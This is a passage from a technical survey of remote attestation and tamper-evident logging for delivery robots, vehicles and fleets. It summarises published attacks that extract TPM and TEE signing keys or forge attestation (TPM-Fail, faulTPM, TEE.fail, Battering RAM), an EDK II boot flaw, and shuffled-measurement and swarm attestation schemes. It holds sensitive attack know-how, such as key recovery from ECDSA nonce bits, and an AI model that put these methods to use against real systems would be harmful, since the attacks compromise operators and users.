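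Gaps can also occur without tampering. In stress tests by Zhao and colleagues, an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its log data because it could not keep up. Nitro lost at most 2.2%, partly because its entries are small (an average of 24 bytes in one test, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger). If a logger drops an entry before tagging it, the log shows no gap, but if it drops the entry afterward, the log fails verification even though nobody tampered with it. An intruder could also overload the logger to hide something.

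None of these systems can reveal an action that never reached the logger. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using a TEE to run and attest the program through which all actions pass, so that a verifier can check that it is the approved version. They have not built this. For a robot, the wiring would also have to prevent any other program from controlling the motors.

### When no report arrives

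If the outside party doesn't receive the 12:08:00 deposit, it can't tell from that alone whether the robot is in an underground car park or has a flat battery, whether someone is jamming its radio, or whether an intruder has stopped the logging program.

Other evidence can help explain why a robot stopped reporting. If its last report showed a battery charge of 3%, the battery probably ran out. If the robot reconnects with a complete and correctly tagged log of the silent period, it had power throughout, and the connection probably failed. However, an intruder who took over during the silence and invented entries from then on could have produced the same log.

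Custos alerts an administrator whenever a machine fails to answer an audit in time. This is sensible in an office network, where machines rarely lose contact, but would be hard to sustain for robots. If 100 robots each missed two audits a day because they lost contact, the operator would receive 73,000 false alerts a year.

The robot also needs a rule for what to do while it is out of contact. Schneier and Kelsey discuss a similar choice for a machine waiting for the trusted server to confirm a log it has just opened. They suggest that high-security applications might wait for the answer, while others could keep working. If no answer comes by a deadline, the machine records the reason and closes the log. Without that entry, an intruder could later delete the whole log and claim that it had never been properly opened.

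*Agent Flight Recorder* lets actions continue when deposits fail, so the period that an intruder could erase grows until the connection returns. If someone jams the robot's connection for ten minutes and breaks in at the end, they can erase the records of those ten minutes and up to a minute before. An operator could also delay deposits deliberately, so Bindschaedler and colleagues want an outside observer to check that deposits arrive regularly.

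Stopping the robot keeps the unreported period short, but it lets anyone with a jammer halt the robot, perhaps in the middle of a road. If the stopping rule is part of the main computer's software, an intruder who controls that computer can disable it, so only uncompromised robots will stop. A separate controller could enforce the rule by cutting power to the motors unless it regularly receives a signed receipt for a deposit. Even then, an intruder can keep the robot moving by depositing false entries, which also produce receipts.

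For a delivery robot, a compromise seems better than either extreme. After a missed deposit, it could slow down and keep its lid locked. After several, it could drive to the nearest safe place and wait there.

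## Laboratory attacks on firmware and attestation keys

The quotes, connections and logs described so far all assume that the signing key has never left the chip and that the first code to run recorded accurate measurements. An attacker who copies the key out of a delivery robot can claim to be running any software that the door controller accepts. Taking over the robot's firmware also lets an attacker use the key to sign false measurements without extracting it. Researchers have tested both assumptions in the laboratory, and some of their attacks were inexpensive.

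### Keys taken from TPMs

In November 2019 Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues published TPM-Fail, an attack that needs neither physical access nor special equipment. They timed two TPMs as they signed messages. One was Intel's, which is firmware running on the computer's own chips, and the other was a separate chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security evaluation. Both could sign with ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves, in which half of each signature is

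*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *r*·*d*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key, *z* is the hash of the message, *r* is the other half of the signature, *n* is a public constant, and *k* is a secret number that the signer uses only once. Anyone who receives the signature and the message knows everything except *k* and *d*. If they learn *k*, they can solve for the private key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s*·*k* − *z*) mod *n*

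The TPMs signed slightly faster when *k* began with several zeros, so the signing time revealed a few bits of *k*. With thousands of signatures, an attacker could calculate *d* from those bits. This took 4 to 20 minutes for a program on the same machine as Intel's TPM, and about five hours for an attacker timing a server's answers over a fast network. Intel corrected its firmware, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail as a reason not to make TEE attestation also depend on a TPM.

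The faulTPM attack, which Jacob, Werling and colleagues published in 2023, requires physical access. AMD's firmware TPM runs on a small security processor inside the main one. The researchers disturbed the power supply to make the security processor accept code it should have rejected, then extracted the TPM's stored secrets, including its keys. They needed two to three hours with the machine and about $200 of equipment. The weakness is in the hardware, so an update cannot remove it from processors already sold.

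### Memory encryption that repeats itself

More recent attacks target TEEs, which keep much of their data in the computer's main memory. The processor encrypts this data before sending it to the memory chips, so someone who taps the wires in between sees only ciphertext. *TEE.fail*, an attack disclosed by Chuang, Seto and colleagues in October 2025, showed that an attacker can recover secrets from this ciphertext.

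Intel's server processors encrypt memory with a method called AES-XTS. In simplified form, it computes

*C* = E(*K*, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *P* is the data, *K* is the processor's secret key, *T* is a value that depends on the data's address in memory, and ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. Nothing in the formula changes with time. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

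Suppose a protected program stores the state of the robot's lid at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 8F, 8F, 3C and 8F there. The observer cannot decrypt them but can tell that the state changed and then changed back. If they also saw that the lid was open at the third reading, they know from then on that 3C means "open".

Signing programs are vulnerable for the same reason. To compute an ECDSA signature, a program commonly splits *k* into short groups of bits and looks up a stored value for each group. With groups of four bits, there are 16 possible values, and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. An observer who can tell the 16 ciphertexts apart learns all of *k* and can then compute the private key from the equation above. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

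Programmers defend against timing attacks like TPM-Fail by writing signing code whose running time does not depend on the secret. This doesn't stop an observer who compares ciphertexts. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the team extracted signing keys from such constant-time code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. AMD had added a feature that hides a protected machine's ciphertext from the software that runs virtual machines, but it cannot hide ciphertext that travels over the wires.

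Intel's older TEE for personal computers mixed a value that changed with every write into its memory encryption, so the ciphertext did not repeat. That design could encrypt at most 512 megabytes, while the server version handles a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues attribute the server version's different encryption method to this larger capacity. The server version also dropped the checks that would detect altered or replayed memory contents.

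The attacker must control the machine's operating system and install a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000, using second-hand parts, an outdated logic analyser, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They conclude that hobbyists could mount the attack. Their conclusion is convincing about the equipment, but the first successful attack also took a team of specialists, and a hobbyist would have to reproduce their analysis.

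Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the researchers expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

### Forged evidence at the highest trust level

Intel sells two kinds of TEE for servers. SGX isolates part of a program, called an enclave, and TDX isolates a whole virtual machine. Attestation for both depends on one small enclave signed by Intel. This enclave holds a key that Intel certified for the particular processor, and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the quotes.

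Chuang and colleagues extracted the certified key from a machine that Intel's system classed as "UpToDate", its fully trusted status. They could then certify their own quote-signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on any computer, even one without a TEE. A verifier would find a valid signature, a certificate chain leading to Intel and a fresh nonce. The measurements would also match the reference values, because the forger would copy them from the published list.

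The trust status doesn't reveal the flaw either. It shows whether a machine has the latest security updates, but no update fixes this flaw, so a vulnerable machine can be fully up to date.

The team tested what forged evidence could do to services in use. BuilderNet is a network that assembles transaction blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. It relies on TDX to prevent its operators from cheating. A malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users' pending transactions undetected.

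The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running software inside TDX. Some dstack applications also use an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU) that produces its own attestation. The researchers presented attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it were their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model without TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

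The attack did not require extracting a key from the GPU. The GPU's evidence was genuine, but it did not identify the computer the GPU was installed in. The user relied on the processor's evidence to identify the computer, and that evidence was forged. A company that sends confidential data to a rented AI server could therefore receive valid evidence from a real GPU while its data went to an unprotected machine.

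Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. In Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, every machine that validates transactions holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave. Without needing the attestation key, the researchers extracted one machine's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A robot fleet that stores one shared secret in every robot would have the same weakness, because a thief would need to open only one robot.

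### Battering RAM and WireTap

Two other teams published attacks on TEE memory in autumn 2025. WireTap, by Seto, Duran and colleagues, uses a similar method to TEE.fail and shares some of its authors, but targets an older type of memory. Battering RAM, by De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, interferes with memory as well as observing it.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
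| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the device does | Redirects memory accesses | Records memory traffic | Records memory traffic |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Protected data on Intel, and false attestation of an altered virtual machine on AMD | An SGX attestation key | A key that certifies SGX and TDX evidence, and an application's signing keys on AMD |
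| Repair for existing processors | None | None | None |

Battering RAM's interposer makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. The processor checks for such duplicates when it starts, so the interposer behaves normally until after the check and then begins redirecting. An attacker can then save encrypted data and later restore it to the same address. The processor decrypts the old data as usual because the encryption does not record when the data was written.

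Sakurai says deterministic encryption is a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail, and that fixing it requires new hardware. Sakurai does not expect a robust fix soon, since Intel discontinued the resistant PC version partly because it was slow. Battering RAM is cheaper because its device doesn't need to record at high speed. However, only WireTap and TEE.fail work by listening alone, and of the three attacks, only TEE.fail works on the newer memory.

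### Are physical attacks out of scope?

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. The companies designed server TEEs for data centres, where they expect the operator to provide physical security, and do not promise complete protection against someone with access to the hardware.

This position has some merit. Every security product has limits, and the companies published theirs before the attacks appeared. Encryption that changes with every write reduces speed and uses memory, and a bank that already has guards and cameras may reasonably choose to do without it.

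But even a guarded data centre doesn't protect customers from the cloud company itself. If a hospital rents a protected virtual machine, the guards keep out burglars, and the TEE protects the data from an intruder who breaks into the company's software. The company, however, employs the guards and can let in anyone it likes. Chuang and colleagues observe that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks admit any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is, so an attacker can join with a server at home.

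Delivery robots work unguarded, which puts them further outside the conditions that the chip makers assume. A repair contractor can keep one overnight with the owner's permission. The operator may also have a reason to cheat. If a building admits only robots whose software limits them to walking pace, an operator with a copied key could run software that allows higher speeds and still send the approved measurements.

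None of the three memory attacks would transfer directly to a typical delivery robot. They target server processors with removable memory modules, while small computers often have their memory soldered to the board. But the servers that support the robot may well be vulnerable to these attacks, including the verifier if its owner runs it in a TEE on rented hardware. The attack on AMD's firmware TPM is closer to the robot's own case, since it targeted ordinary PC processors.

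A manufacturer may still declare physical attacks out of scope for a robot's security chip. The recipient of a report should then add a condition to the conclusion that the robot has the approved software, namely that nobody with access to the hardware has copied its key. The recipient usually cannot check this condition for a robot that operates on the street.

### Lists of trusted machines

Existing processors cannot be repaired, so most proposed defences try to establish who controls a machine. After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check that machines were in a secure data centre, or to accept only listed processors. AMD lets registered cloud providers sign evidence with a key that identifies the provider. Intel introduced signed ownership certificates for its own platforms in 2026. *TEE Anchor* lets any organisation certify the identifiers of its processors, and it supports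 several makes.

Sakurai designed the scheme for an attacker who can extract the keys from their own machine. The attacker can forge any evidence, but Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains the identifier of the processor it came from. That processor is not on the organisation's list, so the verifier rejects the evidence. Sakurai chose to certify the processor's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with every security update, and the organisation would have to issue a new certificate each time.

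The scheme does not protect a listed machine that an attacker can reach. A thief who extracts robot 17's key can forge evidence that carries the robot's identifier, which is on the list. The list still limits the damage, because the thief can impersonate only robot 17, and only until the operator removes it from the list. Without a list, an attacker could use a key from any processor of the right make.

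A dishonest reseller could also extract a processor's key before selling a machine, then wait for the buyer to put the machine on a trusted list. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset the platform's attestation data when they install a machine, which Intel's SGX allows. An operator who buys used robots would need a similar way to replace their keys.

### Revocation and tamper sensing

An issuer revokes a key by adding the key's certificate to a list of certificates that verifiers must reject. The chip maker can do this only after somebody reports the compromise, and it may take time to act. Under *TEE Anchor*, the organisation can withdraw its own certificate at once. In Sakurai's tests, checking the list added less than a millisecond to verification.

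Knowing which key to revoke is hard because copying a key may leave no trace in the robot's measurements, and forged evidence looks the same as genuine evidence. Operators therefore have to rely on indirect signs, such as a robot that has been missing for longer than usual.

Suppose a thief needs two hours to extract a key, the shortest time reported for faulTPM. If the operator revokes the key of any robot that has been silent for an hour, and every door fetches the updated revocation list within 30 minutes, the key stops working at least half an hour before the thief has it. If the operator waits three hours instead, the thief can use the key for up to an hour and a half. But robots often lose contact for innocent reasons, and with the shorter limit someone would have to re-enrol more of them before they could work again.

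This does not help against the repair contractor, who can have the robot without raising suspicion. The operator might later notice that robot 17 had answered a challenge at an apartment door while its own connection showed it in the depot, but a careful thief would use the key only when the real robot was offline.

Revocation is also impractical when a flaw affects every chip of a model. The operator cannot tell which robots' keys have been copied, and revoking them all would stop the fleet. Revocation also would not show whether old reports are genuine, because anyone with a copied key can sign a report today and date it last month. An investigator can rely on the date only if the operator deposited a hash of the report with an outside party when the report was made.

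Tamper sensing is meant to prevent key theft. Payment terminals commonly contain sensors or a mesh of fine wires connected to a battery-powered circuit that erases the keys when someone opens or drills into the case. A similar enclosure around a robot's computer would obstruct faulTPM and the memory attacks, which all require access to the circuit board. It would not protect against TPM-Fail, which needs only a program on the machine or a network connection.

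On a robot, bumps over kerbs, rain and frost could trigger such a circuit's sensor by mistake and disable the robot in the street. Technicians also have to open the case for ordinary repairs, and whoever is authorised to restore the keys afterwards becomes a new target for attackers. The operator's technicians could presumably defeat the sensor if the operator told them to, so a building owner who distrusts the operator would want an independent party to install the keys.

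### A flaw in the first code to run

Keeping the key secret is of little use if the firmware gives the TPM false measurements. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found a flaw in EDK II that could allow this. EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer is switched on. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) credits an internal research model with the discovery. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-based review system had found the flaw in May, about four months before Anthropic's model found it from the source code alone.

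The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, affects machines that load their operating system over a network, which companies often do when setting up many servers at once. A length miscalculation dating from April 2008 lets certain network messages overflow a fixed-size area of memory. An attacker needs no password or physical access, but must be able to reach the machine over the network during the short period when it is starting this way. They can at least crash the machine, and if they know its exact firmware build, they can run their own code before the operating system loads.

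Google's researchers used this in the laboratory to disable the firmware's signature checks. The machine then started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still switched on. A relying party would therefore have been wrong to treat an accurate report that Secure Boot was enabled as proof that the operating system was signed.

An attack like Google's could also undermine measured boot, because the firmware that checks the operating system's signature normally sends the system's hash to the TPM as well. An attacker who can rewrite the signature check in memory can presumably rewrite the routine that sends the hash. In the earlier register example, compromised firmware could start the altered kernel but send the TPM the approved kernel's measurement, 305, instead of 306. The altered kernel could then report the approved controller's measurement, and the register would end at the expected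 value of 591.

The firmware's measurement would still be correct, because the machine took it before the attack, while the approved version was in memory. The signing key would also be secure, and the log would replay without error. The attack breaks the assumption that every approved stage keeps measuring correctly while it runs. An attacker on the network, the weakest in the ranking of attackers, could control every later measurement this way.

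A delivery robot might boot over a network at the depot, when the operator reinstalls the software of a whole fleet, and a compromised computer on the depot's network could attack it then. It probably doesn't boot this way while it waits at a door. An operator whose robots never need network boot can switch it off.

The maintainers of EDK II merged a fix on 15 October and a week later published an advisory rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10. But each hardware maker has to build the fix into its own firmware, and Anthropic expects the fix could take months to reach machines in use. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) notes that the server maker HPE's fixed versions date from 11 to 13 November. By 2 December nobody had reported a real attack, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), although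 exploit code was already public.

In the meantime, a verifier can remove the vulnerable builds from its reference values. If a model's maker has not yet released corrected firmware, the operator must either accept a vulnerable build or take the machines out of service.

Measured boot is more useful when the firmware is sound and the weakness is in a later stage. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) describes real attacks on diplomatic networks in Central Asia. The intruders, who already had administrator access, used old signed boot programs that had not been revoked on the machines. A verifier that also checked the boot program's hash, as Keylime's guide recommends, could have detected the old version. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, publishes hashes of vulnerable boot programs,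 which such a verifier can use as a blocklist.

Firmware can produce unreliable measurements even when nobody has tampered with it. Suhanov (2026) warned in *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* that nobody should trust EDK II's measurements of the partition table, which describes how a disk is divided. The firmware records these measurements in register 5. Suhanov had reported the problems privately in December 2024, received no answer to an enquiry a year later, and knew of no fix when he published them in May 2026. Until the maintainers fix the problems, a matching value in that register is poor evidence that the disk has the expected layout.

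## Timing experiments on moving machines and fleets

An attestation report from sound firmware, signed with a key that nobody has copied, can still be useless to a moving machine. The machine may pass the point where it needed the answer before the verifier finishes, or the evidence may be so old that someone could have changed the software since it was collected. RFC 9334 compares the age of evidence with a threshold, but how long a moving machine can wait depends on its speed and the distance left to that point.

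### A vehicle asks for a green light

In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Dimitrios Nikou and colleagues studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer to turn a traffic light green. They simulated the vehicle and the junction in the driving simulator CARLA and used real equipment for the rest. A small microcontroller served as the vehicle's on-board unit, and a Linux computer with a TPM, running IMA and Keylime, served as the roadside unit.

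Keylime attests the roadside unit, not the vehicle, every few seconds. An intruder who controlled the roadside unit could give anyone a green light, so the unit checks the latest attestation result for its own software before granting a request. The vehicle's on-board unit sends a hardware address and a hash of its firmware with each request, and the roadside unit only looks them up in a table. Altered firmware could send the expected hash, so this check doesn't prove what software the vehicle is running.

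If the roadside unit's software passes, the decision depends on two margins:

response margin = time available − decision time

freshness margin = permitted age − age of the evidence at the decision

The time available is the vehicle's distance from the junction divided by its speed. The roadside unit should grant the request only if the decision arrives within that time and the evidence is still fresh. Otherwise, it can refuse and report whether the decision was too late or the evidence was stale.

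Suppose a vehicle is 200 metres away when it sends its request, the newest evidence is 8 seconds old, and the decision takes 0.3 seconds. The evidence is then 8.3 seconds old when the decision is complete. As in the study, the permitted age equals the time available.

| | Vehicle at 20 m/s | Vehicle at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time available, and permitted age | 10.0 s | 6.7 s |
| Response margin | 10.0 − 0.3 = 9.7 s | 6.7 − 0.3 = 6.4 s |
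| Freshness margin | 10.0 − 8.3 = 1.7 s | 6.7 − 8.3 = −1.6 s |
| Result | Granted | Refused as stale |

The faster vehicle would have received its answer with more than six seconds to spare. A gate that checked only the latest verdict would have let both vehicles through.

Refusing the faster vehicle may not be justified, because both requests rest on the same evidence and the roadside unit is no more likely to be compromised when a vehicle approaches quickly. A fixed limit of ten seconds would let both requests pass. Nikou and colleagues call their rule a conservative policy choice and accept that other limits are equally valid.

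The rule also hides late decisions. If evidence predates the request, then by the time a late decision is made, the evidence is older than the time allowed for the decision. If the permitted age is no longer than that time, the evidence is also stale. The scheme reports staleness first, so an operator with a slow network would see only stale-evidence errors. Evidence produced in response to the request avoids this problem because it can be recent even when the decision is late.

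### What the roadside measurements show

On a quiet network, 50 requests took 423 milliseconds on average. The slowest took 624, and 95% took no more than about 559. Getting the verifier's verdict took only 33 milliseconds of the average. When the researchers flooded the network with about 17,000 messages a second, the average rose to 539 milliseconds. They made only seven measurements during the flood, enough to show that flooding delays decisions but too few to establish by how much. An attacker who could not forge anything might still use flooding to keep an ambulance from getting a green light, though the researchers did not attempt such an attack.

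They then applied the two margins to 60 combinations of distance (20 to 150 metres), speed (50 to 110 km/h) and evidence age. A combination counted as workable if at least 95% of the measured decision times satisfied both margins. With new evidence every two seconds, 46 of the 60 (77%) were workable. With new evidence every ten seconds, the longest gap the verifier allowed, the number fell to 24. Making every decision five times slower had a similar effect, leaving 27 workable at the two-second interval. The interval is much easier to change than the decision speed, since it is only a setting.

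The same data give the distance at which a vehicle must send its request:

minimum distance = speed × (0.56 s + age of the evidence at the request)

At 110 km/h, this distance is 17 metres with new evidence, 78 metres with evidence two seconds old, and 323 metres with evidence ten seconds old. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would cover only 16 metres with ten-second-old evidence. It can also usually stop and wait, so these delays matter much less for it than for a road vehicle.

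All 14 unworkable combinations failed on freshness. No measured decision was late, although the slowest took 624 milliseconds and the shortest time available was 655. The 77% therefore depends heavily on the permitted age of the evidence, and doesn't show that TPM-based attestation is too slow for a quarter of such requests. A fixed limit of three seconds would have made all 60 combinations workable, because evidence renewed every two seconds would never have been more than 2.62 seconds old at the decision.

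In other respects the study was too optimistic. It counted the whole journey to the junction as available time, but a real controller needs some of that time to change the lights and clear crossing traffic. The researchers calculated the evidence ages from the renewal schedule because Keylime's timestamps are accurate only to a second. They tested one vehicle at a time and used an ordinary network instead of vehicle radio.

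The setup was also weak because the measured system, the verifier and the program that made the decision all ran on the roadside unit. When the researchers altered a file that the policy covered, the next measurement detected the change. But an intruder in full control of the unit could ignore the verdict and turn the light green anyway. Nikou and colleagues suggest moving the verifier to another computer or having the signal controller obtain the verdict itself.

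### Measuring memory without stopping the machine

The roadside unit could keep working during attestation because IMA hashes files as programs open them. Designs such as VRASED reread the controller's memory at every check, and nothing else can run until they finish. *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices* (Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2018) describes a fire alarm that reads its temperature sensor every second. On the small computer tested in the paper, measuring one gigabyte of memory would take about seven seconds. If a fire broke out just after the measurement began, the alarm would not sound until the measurement ended.

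A robot's control loop has even less time to spare. During VRASED's 0.45-second measurement, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels almost 70 centimetres, and a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second misses 450 updates.

Simply allowing interruptions would let malware escape detection. Malware in the second half of memory could wait until the routine had measured the first half, copy itself there, restore the approved code in its old place, and let the routine continue. Every block would look correct when the routine reached it, but the memory as a whole would never have been in the state the result described.

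One remedy is to let other programs run during the measurement but make memory read-only. The controller can lock all memory at the start and release each block after measuring it, so the result describes the memory as it was at the start. Or it can lock each block as it measures it and release them all at the end, so the result describes the memory as it was at the end. The second method misses malware that erases itself before the routine reaches it. Locking needs hardware that can change memory permissions while the device runs, and a control program that has to write to a locked block must still wait.

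Another remedy is to take measurements at a better time. Carpent and colleagues note that a device that measures itself on a schedule, as in *ERASMUS*, can fit measurements around its other work, or abandon one when an urgent task arrives and restart it later. The operator then learns of malware only when the results are next collected. A delivery robot could measure itself while parked, but if it did so only while parked, the results would never show malware that was present only while it was driving.

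### The odds of escaping a shuffled check

SMARM, which three of the same researchers published in 2018, allows interruptions but hides the order in which it measures memory. It divides memory into *n* blocks and derives a random order from the device's key and the verifier's nonce. It measures each block without interruption and lets other tasks run between blocks. The verifier has the same key, so it can reconstruct the order and check the result.

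Rattanavipanon (2019), in *Secure Remote Attestation for Safety-Critical Embedded and IoT Devices*, calculates how often malware can escape detection. The malware fits into one block and can calculate from the elapsed time how many blocks the measurement routine has covered, but not which ones. If the malware stays put, the routine is certain to reach it. Its best strategy is to move to a random block before each measurement.

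Suppose the routine has measured *i* blocks. The malware lands in one of the *n* − *i* unmeasured blocks with probability (*n* − *i*)/*n*. If it does, the routine picks that block next with probability 1/(*n* − *i*). The chance that the next measurement finds the malware is therefore

(*n* − *i*)/*n* × 1/(*n* − *i*) = 1/*n*

The number of blocks already measured cancels out, so each of the *n* measurements has the same chance of finding the malware. The chance of escaping all of them is

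(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ

This is 34.9% for 10 blocks and 36.6% for 100. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*e*, or about 36.8%.

A single shuffled check is therefore weak evidence, but the verifier can repeat it with a new order each time. Malware that stays on the device has to escape every check, so its chance of escaping *m* checks is about *e*^−*m*. That is 13.5% for two checks and 0.09% for seven. Both Rattanavipanon and Carpent et al. state that 13 checks bring the chance below one in a million. For a memory with many blocks, 13 is slightly too few, because *e*^−13 is about 2.3 in a million, and it takes 14 checks to get below one in a million.

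Larger malware is less likely to escape, since every part of it has to avoid detection. If it fills *s* blocks, its chance of escaping one check is about *e*^−*s*. The defence also depends on keeping the order secret. Malware that can identify the first measured block can move there at once and stay, which raises its chance of escape to 1 − 1/*n*, or 99% for 100 blocks. If it can read the order in advance, it always escapes. Keeping the order secret does not help detect malware that erases itself when a check begins.

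### SMARM with real-time tasks

The original SMARM prototype relied on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of isolation, and its designers did not test the prototype alongside time-critical tasks. For SMARM+, Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon instead moved the measuring code into TrustZone-M, a protected area available on many commercial microcontrollers, and ran the ordinary real-time operating systems FreeRTOS and Zephyr outside it. To test the effect on such tasks, they ran one 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second and recorded how much of its normal rate it kept during attestation.

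With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the tasks kept almost their full rates. With 2,048-byte blocks, the 100 Hz and 1,000 Hz tasks fell to about 55% of their full rates on FreeRTOS and 65% on Zephyr. With 4,096-byte blocks, every task fell to about 27% on FreeRTOS and 32% on Zephyr.

The result for the slowest task is surprising because the task runs only once every 100 milliseconds and measuring a 4,096-byte block takes less than four, so the pauses alone should barely affect it. The likely explanation is that the operating system keeps time by counting interrupts from a timer, perhaps one per millisecond, and loses count when interrupts stay off for longer than that. Measuring a 1,024-byte block takes just under a millisecond, which would be short enough to avoid this. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon mention that long protected operations can disturb timekeeping on these chips, but treat it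 as a separate problem. If lost timer interrupts are the cause, the 1,024-byte limit is specific to this processor and timer, and a faster chip could use larger blocks.

Small blocks create a storage problem because the block order has to stay in protected memory. The test memory had 512 blocks of 1,024 bytes. Each block number took 9 bits, so the order filled 576 bytes. With 64-byte blocks, it would have filled 13 kilobytes. SMARM+ offers two ways to save space.

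- **SMARM+PRNG** keeps one bit per block to record whether it has measured that block. At each step it draws a random number *r* and measures the *r*th block still remaining. For 512 blocks, this takes 64 bytes.
- **SMARM+FPE** encrypts the step number with a cipher whose output is always a valid block number. Different steps give different outputs, so the routine visits every block exactly once. This takes 16 bytes for any number of blocks.

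With 1,024-byte blocks, a complete check takes 490 milliseconds with the original method, 526 with SMARM+PRNG and 726 with SMARM+FPE. With 64-byte blocks, SMARM+PRNG takes over nine seconds, because it has to search a long list at every step.

None of this lowers the 37% chance of escape. Seven checks with SMARM+PRNG would take at least 3.7 seconds, during which a delivery robot could keep driving for more than five metres. The security proof for SMARM+ shows only that malware cannot predict the complete order, but malware needs to identify just one measured block. The same reasoning probably rules that out, as long as nothing leaks through side effects such as timing, which the proof does not cover.

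### Combining the reports of a fleet

If an operator attests each robot separately, the verifier's work grows with the size of the fleet. In *SEDA* (2015), Asokan, Brasser and colleagues proposed that neighbouring devices check one another and combine the results. When two robots first become neighbours, they agree on a shared key, and each stores the other's approved measurement, signed by the operator.

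1. The verifier sends a nonce to any one robot.
2. That robot passes a request to its neighbours, which pass it on to theirs. Each robot accepts the first sender as its parent and ignores later copies, so the robots form a tree and none counts twice.
3. Each robot collects the totals from its children, adds them up, and sends its parent the number of robots below it, the number that passed, and a measurement of its own software.
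4. The parent compares that measurement with the approved value it has stored.
5. The robot at the top signs the final totals and its own measurement and returns them to the verifier.

Robots on the same level of the tree can work at the same time, so how long attestation takes depends mainly on the number of levels. If every robot has two children, a tree of a million robots has 20 levels. Asokan and colleagues simulated fleets of up to a million devices and found their method much more efficient than attesting each device separately.

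Later designs also changed who does the final check. SCRAPS (2022), designed for devices that exchange messages through a publish-and-subscribe service, delegates verification to a proxy that nobody has to trust. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets a cloud service run the attestation for an owner who does not fully trust it. Every device has a TPM and produces an authentication tag for its report. Each parent combines its children's tags with its own by exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit. For example, the tags 1011, 0110 and 0001 combine to 1100. The cloud service computes the expected combined tag and compares it with the actual one.

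On a Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM, one attestation took 529 milliseconds. Hsu and colleagues used this figure to simulate attesting a tree of 100,000 devices, which took 3.2 seconds when each parent had two children, 2.07 seconds with four and 1.67 seconds with eight. SEDA was faster in the same simulation because it does not wait for a TPM. These totals need some caution because they are hard to reconcile with the 5.3 seconds that Hsu and colleagues report for a single path of five levels, when the tree with two children per parent has 17 levels.

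### When robots vouch for one another

Combining reports discards information that the operator may need. With SEDA, the verifier might learn that 998 of 1,000 robots passed, but not which two failed. This is useful when a factory wants to hide the details of its equipment from an outside inspector, but a door controller deciding whether to let robot 17 through needs that robot's own result. ESAU does pass on each device's software measurement, but Hsu and colleagues concede that if the combined tag is wrong, it is difficult to tell which report caused the error.

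The verifier also no longer sees direct evidence from most of the fleet, and relies on each parent to check its children and add up the results correctly. SEDA protects the checking code and keys from malware, but assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware. *Toward a Secure and Scalable Attestation* calls this assumption unrealistic for large deployments, and the assumption is especially doubtful for robots that work on the street. In a tree of 1,023 robots where each parent has two children, a robot just below the top reports the results for 510 others. A thief who extracted its keys could report all of them healthy, even if they had been switched off. If each robot were attested separately, the thief could falsify only that robot's result.

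Lost connections have a similar effect. If that robot drops out, the verifier may receive nothing from the 510 below it. Asokan and colleagues count unreachable devices as compromised, reasoning that neither kind is working properly. Under that rule, one flat battery could lead an operator to take half the fleet out of service.

Movement makes this more likely. The basic version of SEDA assumes that the connections between devices stay the same during a run, though a variant is described for devices that move. ESAU assumes a fixed network, such as a factory. *Toward secure and efficient attestation for highly dynamic swarms* (Ranise, 2017) found most collective schemes either resource-intensive or unsuitable for networks that change quickly. The devices' speed matters a good deal. In a run of 3.2 seconds, two delivery robots driving in opposite directions at 1.5 metres per second move about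 10 metres further apart and may well stay in radio range. Two cars driving in opposite directions at 30 metres per second move 192 metres further apart.

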